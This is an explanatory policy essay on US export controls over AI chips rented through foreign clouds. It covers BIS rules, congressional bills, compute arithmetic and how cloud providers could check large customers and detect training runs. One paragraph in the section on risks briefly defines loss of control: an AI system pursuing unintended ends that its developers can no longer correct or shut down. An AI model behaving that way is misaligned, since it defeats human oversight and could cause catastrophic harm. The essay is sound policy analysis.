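# Renting AI chips through the cloud: which export-control goals can cloud rules serve?

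## Renting AI chips and the two goals of control

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips companies use to build advanced artificial intelligence. These controls have mainly governed who may receive a chip, so a Chinese company that could not get a licensed chip has been able to rent the same model in a data centre in another country, sending its programs and data and receiving the results over the internet. Using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip is usually called remote access. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, provides Chinese companies with computing power from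 chips in South-East Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China outright, which would breach the controls on who may receive a chip and is a separate matter from renting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting shipments of advanced chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. By 2026, the chip controls generally covered shipments to China and Macau, and shipments elsewhere to any company headquartered there or whose ultimate parent was, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS loosened the chip controls in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review.

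### Chips, clouds and models

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's well-known H100, is a processor specialised for performing very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in building and running an AI model. A cloud provider owns these chips, keeps them in data centres and rents them out. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe data centres with tens of thousands of these chips, and give the large upfront cost of building such centres as one reason AI developers often rent. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the customer gets the use of the machines, installs its own software and decides what to run.

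Buying and renting AI chips can give the user the same computing power, but renting leaves the supplier with more control. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that once an exporter has shipped a chip, nobody can recall it or govern its use, and a buyer can gather individually harmless chips into a large cluster. A rental customer keeps no chips when the rental ends. The provider bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much computing each customer uses, and it can cut a customer off at any time. Egan and Heim conclude that cloud access allows more precise control than chip sales do, and they advise against banning cloud access outright. Their argument assumes that a government can make the provider act on its usage data, which is harder when the provider is foreign.

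Renting chips also differs from querying a hosted model, such as a chatbot. The developer runs the hosted model and can build in safeguards against misuse. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that users of hosted models can typically send queries but not change the model, although some developers sell a limited form of retraining. A customer who rents only the chips brings its own model, so the safeguards on a developer's hosted model don't apply.

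A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, and the amount of computing it takes grows with use. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour, for example to improve its legal drafting or to stop it refusing certain requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of hardware controls, puts the computing needed for fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of that used in the original training.

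Some developers publish the weights of their models, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone can download these open-weight models, fine-tune them and run them on rented chips. Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer cannot undo the release. A customer who wants a capable model may therefore not need to train one.

### Measuring computing power

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. Chips seldom reach their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is called its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable working figure for large training runs.

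An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This "dense" figure excludes the speedup from a feature that lets the chip skip some zeros. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) rounds it to 1,000 trillion, equating 5,000 trillion operations a second with five H100s or 16 of Nvidia's older A100s. The arithmetic for one H100 at 40% utilisation is as follows.

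| Quantity | One H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, dense 16-bit | 989 trillion FLOP per second |
| Speed at 40% utilisation | about 396 trillion FLOP per second |
| Work in an hour | about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Work in a day | about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Work in a year | about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP |

Pilz and colleagues identify OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first training run to pass 10^25 FLOP. That much computation takes roughly 290,000 H100-days, or 10,000 H100s running for 29 days. A fine-tuning run one hundredth that size, the top of the typical range, would occupy 100 H100s for 29 days.

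US regulators use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. For the H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, among the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023.

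Regulators can also add up TPP across many chips. The remote-access rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. TPP leaves out utilisation and time, so it measures how much hardware a customer can use, not how much work the customer does with it.

### Two goals

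People who want to control AI chips can have different goals. A fixed-capability goal is to keep certain actors from reaching a stated level of AI capability, no matter how advanced the leading developers are at the time. For example, the goal might be that no terrorist group has a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. A frontier-relative goal is to keep certain actors a margin behind the frontier, however capable they become in absolute terms. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and the scale of computing behind them. For example, a government might want a rival's best models to stay two years behind its own country's best.

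An actor can stay far behind the frontier and still reach the forbidden capability. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a model in which a developer who invests i dollars gets performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. The price performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Any fixed level of performance therefore gets cheaper to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and any fixed budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. In their illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual all start without some "Capability X". The large investor gets it first,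 then the company, then the individual, and by that time the large investor's models can do much more.

An example with invented numbers shows how controls can meet one goal and fail the other. Suppose that training a model with Capability X takes 10^25 FLOP today, that the leading developer spends this much on each run, and that controls hold a rival to 10^24. Suppose also that the compute needed for any given capability halves every nine months, the rate from image recognition. The rival needs a tenfold reduction, or about 3.3 halvings, so it can train a model with Capability X after 30 months. The leader has also had 30 months of progress, so the rival is as far behind as before. The controls have then met a frontier-relative goal of keeping the rival two years behind, but failed a fixed-capability goal of never letting it have Capability X. If the leader also enlarges its runs, as leading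 developers have done, the margin widens, but the rival still gets Capability X after 30 months. Controls can also fail only the frontier-relative goal, if the rival is level with the leader before anybody has built a model with Capability X.

A FLOP limit is a poor proxy for either goal unless it is regularly revised. Each year, developers can build more capable models without exceeding the limit, and growing budgets allow more developers to exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

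How long a lead lasts depends partly on how one measures it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat, and assume that both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit the gap can last for ever. (The dividing line, under mild conditions, is whether performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing.)

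The gap between the same two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. If a weaker model fails 1% of the steps in a task and a stronger one fails 0.5%, they succeed on a ten-step task about 90% and 95% of the time, and the longest tasks they finish half the time have about 69 and 138 steps. If both error rates fall to a tenth of those levels, the ten-step success rates become almost equal, at 99.0% and 99.5%, but the task lengths rise to about 690 and 1,390 steps, a gap ten times as large. Fogelson and colleagues observe the same pattern in chess, where the strongest engines may keep improving but a cheap smartphone already beats any human champion.

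### Three risks

Which goal is better depends on the danger a government is worried about. Misuse by small groups seems to call for a fixed-capability goal. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of a model that reliably helps its user reproduce a software vulnerability, automate a phishing campaign or carry out key steps towards a biological weapon. Much of the harm becomes possible once a model can do these things at all, even if better models exist elsewhere.

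*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens computing power to fissile material and argues from the history of nuclear controls that export controls on computing power substantially limit what rogue actors can do. The analogy is imperfect because better software reduces the computing power needed for a given AI capability every year, which does not happen with the uranium needed for a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the more modest claim that such measures may influence when a capability becomes available, and to whom, without preventing it altogether. A model can also be dangerous without being large. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that much work in three days. They worry that similar biological design tools could help somebody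 make a weapon, though they do not call AlphaFold itself one.

Frontier models still matter somewhat, even for misuse. There is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can reach or how fast an attack can be. Defenders with better models may also find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this kind of defense is plausible in cybersecurity but much less so in biotechnology, where a stronger model may not easily lead to a cure for what a weaker one helped design.

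The frontier-relative goal seems to fit rivalry between great powers, since military and economic advantage depend largely on comparison with rivals. In a 2022 speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The official reasons for the chip controls are more mixed. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cited restricting China's ability to modernise its military, and the 2022 controls also rested on concern about weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. A lead in the newest models does not stop a state from tracking dissidents by their faces, because that only takes software that works well enough,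 and face recognition had very low error rates years ago.

Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. If one such system could cause a catastrophe, its developer's nationality matters little, and the danger probably appears first at the frontier. This seems to call for a fixed-capability goal that applies to every developer, including the leaders. One can also argue for a frontier-relative goal, because a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and test its models, but this depends on the leader choosing to use its lead that way.

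Several authors have proposed international caps on training for this kind of reason. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include numerical limits on computing. The thresholds at which these four would ban training outright range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the lowest would take about 1,000 H100s a month, and reaching the highest would take 100,000 H100s nearly ten months.

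## How renting chips fell outside export controls

Renting a chip in a foreign data centre does not move the chip, so until late 2026 US export controls usually did not cover such rentals. BIS had publicly expressed concern about this by October 2023. Over the next three years, BIS and Congress tried several remedies, most of which never took effect.

### What counts as an export

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the Act lets the President control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, and the President has delegated that power to BIS. BIS exercises the power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

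The regulations reach well beyond US territory. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) lists what they cover: everything inside the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign-made items with enough US content, and some foreign products that come directly from US technology or software. BIS can therefore control an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and bought by a company in Malaysia. However, its power applies only to particular events, and a rental did not appear to be one of them.

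The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export mainly as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also counts, which lawyers call a deemed export. CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 734.14* defines a re-export as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item or what it is used for within one foreign country.

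Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s and rents them to a company in Shanghai. BIS can require a licence for the shipment to Malaysia because it is an export or re-export. The Shanghai company then sends its training data to Malaysia and receives a trained model. The chips stay in Malaysia, and before 2025 BIS had no specific control on the model weights sent to Shanghai.

This reading is weakest on in-country transfers, because one could argue that the rental gives the chips a new end user. In practice, though, the data-centre operator, which keeps possession of the chips, counted as the end user. BIS's advice to cloud companies supported this view.

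### BIS's advice to cloud providers

That advice is much older than the chip controls. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered five questions about "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new services that let customers run programs on other people's machines over the internet. Its main answer was that providing computational capacity was not subject to the regulations, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

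Some activities were still controlled. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer would be exporting them. Separate rules required any US person to get a licence before providing a service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, and BIS confirmed that these rules applied to computing services. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could need a licence without being certain. But BIS did not tell providers to investigate, and the company asking for advice had said that providers could not see what programs their customers ran. The part of the law closest to a fixed-capability goal therefore depended on what providers happened to know.

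BIS had regulated remote use before, as a condition on shipments. Under an exception called APP, exporters could send some computers abroad without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them in person or over a network. BIS said in 2009 that this condition could apply to a cloud provider, but not where a customer's work might run on any of many machines, with no way to tell which. This reasoning fits the pooled clouds of 2009 better than a modern AI cluster, where a customer training a large model typically reserves particular machines for weeks. The main conclusion, that the provider ships nothing, does not depend on whether machines are pooled.

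Later advice built on the same idea. Latham & Watkins describe a 2011 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that letting customers use a program on a US server without downloading it was not an export of software, because the customer sends in data and gets processed data back. In 2016 BIS amended the regulations so that storing unclassified technology or source code on a foreign server was not an export if the owner encrypted it end to end and met certain other conditions.

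Latham & Watkins notes that the opinions addressed specific cases and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. They still gave the industry a working principle, and they were the closest thing to an official answer when BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022.

### Chips "for an entity" headquartered in China

The October 2022 controls depended largely on where a chip was going. A Chinese company could therefore set up a subsidiary in, say, Singapore to buy the chips. BIS closed that route in October 2023 with a rule that, according to The National Law Review, took effect on 16 November. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any other country "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

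A Chinese company building its own data centre in Malaysia now needed licensed chips, but a Malaysian company building the same data centre to rent to Chinese customers generally did not. The word "for" could be read more broadly to cover some of these rentals. If a Chinese customer signs a contract for a whole cluster before the operator orders the chips, it is natural to say that the operator bought them for that customer.

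Few people read the rule that way at the time. BIS had said since 2009 that computing services were outside the regulations, and the 2023 wording looked like a test of the recipient's ownership. In the rule's preamble, BIS also expressed concern that China might use infrastructure as a service to undermine the chip controls, and it asked the public how it might regulate such services. BIS probably would not have asked if it thought the rule already covered rentals. The remote-access rule of November 2026 returned to the 2023 wording.

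The 2023 rule probably made renting more attractive, since a Chinese company that could no longer own chips abroad could still become a tenant.

### The identity checks proposed in January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for US cloud providers, based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting US servers, attacking US targets from them and disappearing before investigators could find out who they were. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also addressed the risk of foreigners using US clouds to train models that could help with cyberattacks.

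US providers of infrastructure as a service would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, as well as the identities of the ultimate owners of corporate customers. The checks would have applied to rentals of any size, even a foreign student renting one small server, because a hacker needs no more than that. Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts linked to particular foreign persons or countries.

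The reporting duty for AI was much narrower. A provider would have had to tell Commerce, normally within 15 days, when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training run. Commerce was to define which models counted. Until it did, Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data centre with fast connections and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second.

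The threshold of 10^26 operations covers only very large runs. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 dense 16-bit operations a second needs about 101,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation it would take 29 days to reach the threshold. A run on the scale of GPT-4, at around 10^25 operations, would have fallen well below it, and almost any fine-tuning run would have been smaller still. The identity checks might still have helped investigators trace a small customer after an attack, but Commerce would not have been told about the customer's model in advance.

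The proposal was also limited to US providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian-owned data centre with Nvidia chips could have kept renting them to anyone without checking customers or reporting on them. Its purpose was to gather information, so a Chinese company that gave its real name and reported its training run would not have needed a licence.

Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked Biden's AI order. This removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty, but Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained in force.

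### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the far broader Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies would face few limits. China and other arms-embargoed countries would remain largely shut out. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, would have national quotas, and data-centre operators that met security conditions would have additional ways to obtain chips. The basic quota was about 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

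The rule affected renting mainly by limiting how many chips could be in the places where Chinese companies rented them. It did not require a licence for each rental. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer published the weights. This control reached rented computing in a different way, because it applied to what a customer might take away from the data centre.

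Companies were to begin complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule has remained unenforced since, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

BIS issued guidance on the same day. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it warned that giving others access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying that access could therefore require a licence under catch-all controls, which apply because of what a supplier knows about the end use, even when the item and destination would not otherwise need a licence.

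The guidance went further than the 2009 opinion by naming AI training as a possible problem, but it kept much of the same structure. A provider was at risk if it knew its customer was working for Chinese military intelligence, but usually not if it was renting to a Chinese company that wanted a better shopping assistant, however large the training run. In late July 2026, Freshfields wrote that export controls still did not generally stop data centres from renting chips to customers who would need a licence to receive them.

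### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had meanwhile been trying to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it as H.R. 2683 in April 2025. A bipartisan group of senators led by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025, and the House passed H.R. 2683 by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

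H.R. 2683 would add remote access to what the government can control and license under the 2018 Act. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a different location than the item. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access, so a company could violate the rules through carelessness.

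Latham & Watkins explain that before the bill could restrict remote access, BIS would have to write regulations specifying the items, the licence requirements and the policy for reviewing applications. BIS could restrict only very large clusters of AI chips or regulate a much wider range of technology. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises the bill as prohibiting foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a licence, which overstates the bill's immediate effect.

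The catch-all controls already reached some services, and in November 2026 BIS issued its remote-access rule without waiting for the bill. McCormick's argument that without the bill BIS "has no authority to require a license" for training on remotely accessed chips is therefore too broad. The bill would still give BIS a clearer legal basis and make it harder for a company to argue in court that using a chip is different from exporting one.

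### Which cloud services?

The House and Senate bills differ considerably in scope, partly in the kinds of service they cover. Both bills use categories from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency. Infrastructure as a service is the plain rental of machines. With platform as a service, the customer can supply data and code while the provider's software organises the training run. Software as a service gives the customer a finished application, such as a hosted chatbot. The table below compares the bills with IAPS's proposed amendment.

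| Type of service | S. 3519 | IAPS's proposal | H.R. 2683 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | Not covered | Covered | Apparently covered |
| Software | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently covered |

IAPS argues that the Senate text is too narrow because a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. This seems right, since the chips do the same work either way. A control that depended on how a service was packaged would encourage providers to change the packaging.

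The Senate bill also covers fewer items and people. It applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology. The House bill covers anything subject to the regulations, including ordinary products not on any list. The Senate bill applies to governments, companies and people connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the House definition covers any foreign person whose access the Secretary considers a serious risk.

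Including software services could give BIS power over who may query an American AI model. IAPS illustrate the uncertainty with a 2026 letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on military-intelligence controls and referred to sending or taking the models out of the country, but it did not make clear whether it covered foreigners typing questions into a hosted model. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests that it thought the letter did, but IAPS doubt whether existing law supports that reading. They still leave open the option of including software services, because a carefully drafted provision could limit a power that the executive branch is already trying to use.

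### The case for the bill and the objections

Supporters say the bill only makes the existing chip controls consistent. Lawler told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" those controls, according to the Associated Press. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories cited the Chinese company Tencent's access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese provider. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. If that estimate is roughly right, the gap in the controls is large enough to matter for a frontier-relative goal.

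The evidence for military harm is less direct. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories cite research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found that nearly three-quarters of suppliers in a set of Chinese military AI contracts were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This makes it hard to separate commercial customers from military ones, which supports basing a rule on nationality rather than known end use. The research does not show that those suppliers trained their products on rented American chips, or that they needed so many chips that losing access would have stopped them.

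The Senate bill mentions dangers that sound more like fixed-capability concerns. Its examples of remote access include training models that can help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction, conduct offensive cyber operations or carry out surveillance that undermines human rights. But the bill would authorise controls on access by the countries it names, so it would do little about dangerous customers from other countries.

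The uncertainty creates difficulties for cloud companies. Latham & Watkins warn that a company could lose access to its cloud resources while a licence application is pending, and suggest that providers screen customers, rewrite contracts and keep better records of who uses their machines. The negligence standard adds to these burdens, since a provider would have to worry about what it should have known as well as what it knew.

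Nvidia had a more direct commercial interest. It said in July 2026 that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Data centres that rent to Chinese companies buy many of its chips, so restricting their customers would also restrict Nvidia's sales. By November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, Nvidia was warning buyers about legal risks under the bill and had decided not to sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. At the end of that month, it signalled that it was open to some government limits on exporting advanced chips to US adversaries.

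A broader objection is that controls encourage customers to buy elsewhere. A former congressman makes this argument against three related chip bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

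Applied to renting, the argument would be that a Chinese company using Nvidia chips in Malaysia is at least not using Huawei's. But Huawei's sales grew while renting was still generally legal, so access to American chips abroad did not prevent the shift to Huawei. Restricting renting would hurt Chinese developers less if Chinese factories could replace the lost capacity. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes a Tencent executive calling limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in AI, which suggests that the factories could not replace it quickly.

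*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar had introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. This would burden honest providers less, but a provider that profits from a suspicious customer would have little reason to report it.

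### The Senate in December 2026

The Senate had not passed S. 3519 by early December 2026, but restrictions on remote access were moving through Congress in another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Senator Jim Banks had got that bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package. The bill now contained language backed by McCormick to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

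Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described the bill's chip restrictions as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them, while Eastland described a sales ban lasting at least 18 months. In both accounts, Congress would impose some restrictions itself, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would leave the choice to BIS. Both chambers still had to pass the defence package.

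## What a cloud provider can learn about a large training run

A provider cannot apply a rule about AI training unless it can tell which customers are training models and on what scale. Providers do not normally inspect their customers' programs or data, and many advertise that they won't. But they record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. For a frontier training run, those records give a fair estimate of the computing used, as long as the customer rents all the chips from one provider under one name.

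### From chip-hours to FLOP

The estimate is a simple multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The provider knows from its billing records how many chips were used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. The provider must assume a utilisation figure or work it out from hardware readings, such as the number of instructions a chip has executed or the data moving in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues call the whole calculation compute accounting.

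Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of this size would take about 350 million H100-hours. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 146,000 H100s. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $700 million. xAI trained Grok 4 in its own data centre, but a cloud provider would find it very hard to overlook a customer renting the same capacity.

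The estimate is rough. If utilisation were 30% or 50%, the same chip-hours would amount to 3.75 × 10^26 or 6.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculation also assumes 16-bit numbers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some developers have trained large models on 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, whereas the dense 16-bit speed used here gives about 38,000.

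A customer's total is also only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, since the customer may have used the chips for several things. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers try many versions first. A customer billed for 350 million H100-hours may therefore have used only a quarter of them for the final run. A provider would still recognize such a customer as large, but these errors make a precise legal threshold hard to apply to customers near it.

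Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of several others. The table below summarises what they found about the information that providers hold.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
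| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but training probably becomes less efficient |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Some do | Yes, but training probably becomes less efficient |
| Code, data, design of the model | No | Does not arise |

Providers therefore know how much computing an account uses much better than they know who is behind it.

### Identity checks for the largest customers

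Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme was meant to fix that weakness for the customers who use the most computing. It adapts the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering, but requires the full checks only above a threshold of total computing. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4. If that amount is taken as 10^25 FLOP, a customer would reach it by renting, for example, 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

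Above the threshold, a provider would collect the customer's registration documents, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify everyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, and record their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. It would check these details against government registers and ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to anyone else. The provider would then report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Signs of high risk might include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's best models need.

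Most of these checks could happen before the work began, because orders for thousands of chips usually involve negotiations with a sales team, and customers have to book scarce chips in advance. For customers whose use grows gradually, the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

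More customers are probably near the threshold now than in 2023. Egan and Heim expected few difficult cases there, because they thought most customers would use either far less computing or far more. That was reasonable when GPT-4 was at the frontier, but a run of 10^25 FLOP is now a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's, and many more developers can afford one.

The government would revise the threshold regularly. According to Egan and Heim, better algorithms would justify lowering it, while better defences against AI misuse would justify raising it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators give new models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing than earlier models needed. This procedure suits a fixed-capability goal. A government with a frontier-relative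 goal might instead raise the threshold as the leading developers' runs grew, and the checks would then miss increasingly capable models.

### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that, beyond checking identities, providers should protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules.

Record keeping is easy for cloud providers because they already keep detailed records for billing, marketing and fraud detection. Enforcing rules against an account is also easy because the provider controls the machines. It can shut a customer out, reduce the number of chips the customer can use or stop a particular job.

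Heim and colleagues think that good commercial security practice stops most opportunistic thieves but is almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state. This matters for export controls because a company that steals the weights of a finished model does not need 146,000 chips to train its own.

A provider can probably establish who a large customer is, how much computing it uses and whether it is training a model. It cannot currently check which data went into the training, or which model a customer is running, without looking at the customer's files. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a protected area where even the provider cannot see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more development, a customer could use this area to prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. A customer with something to hide would presumably decline to provide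 such proof unless the law required it.

Enforcing a limit on how much computing certain companies may rent requires little of this more advanced verification. A provider that knows who owns its customer and how many chips the customer has can apply the limit without knowing anything about the model.

The four roles depend on the provider being willing to act against a customer. When a developer owns its data centres or has a close partnership with a provider, both sides gain from the developer's progress. Heim and colleagues warn that the two may collude on false reports, and suggest outside inspections, whistleblower schemes and licences for providers. A small provider that gets most of its income from one large customer has a similar conflict of interest.

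### Telling training from inference

A cloud provider can't tell from a large bill what a customer did with the chips it rented. A company with a popular chatbot may use as many chips for inference as another uses to train a new model. Heim and colleagues call the task of telling these uses apart "workload classification."

A provider should be able to recognise frontier training fairly easily. The customer runs tens of thousands of chips, linked by fast connections, at a steady load for weeks. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but little data passes to or from the internet. Inference load tends to rise and fall with demand, and a stream of questions and answers passes between the data centre and outside users. A provider can observe these differences without reading any of the data.

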